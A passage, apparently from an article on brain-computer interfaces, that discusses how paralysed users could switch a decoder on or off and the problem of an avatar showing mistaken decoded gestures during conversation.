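Users who can move their eyes could operate an on-screen button, as Harrell does for his cursor. Others would need a switch controlled by brain signals. In the 2022 spelling trial, an attempted hand squeeze ended a sentence only if the decoder gave it a probability of at least 80%. A squeeze might be too similar to a raised fist in a system that also decodes gestures. Attempted foot or toe movement is an alternative. It was the most popular choice in the Dutch survey when people picked a body part other than the hand, but an array over the mouth and hand areas may not detect it well.

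An off switch can't prevent false gestures during a conversation, because the user wants the avatar to be active then. NIH notes that Harrell could correct decoded sentences with his cursor. But the other person would see a mistaken nod before the user could correct it. The system could show each gesture to the user for approval first, but this would add another delay.
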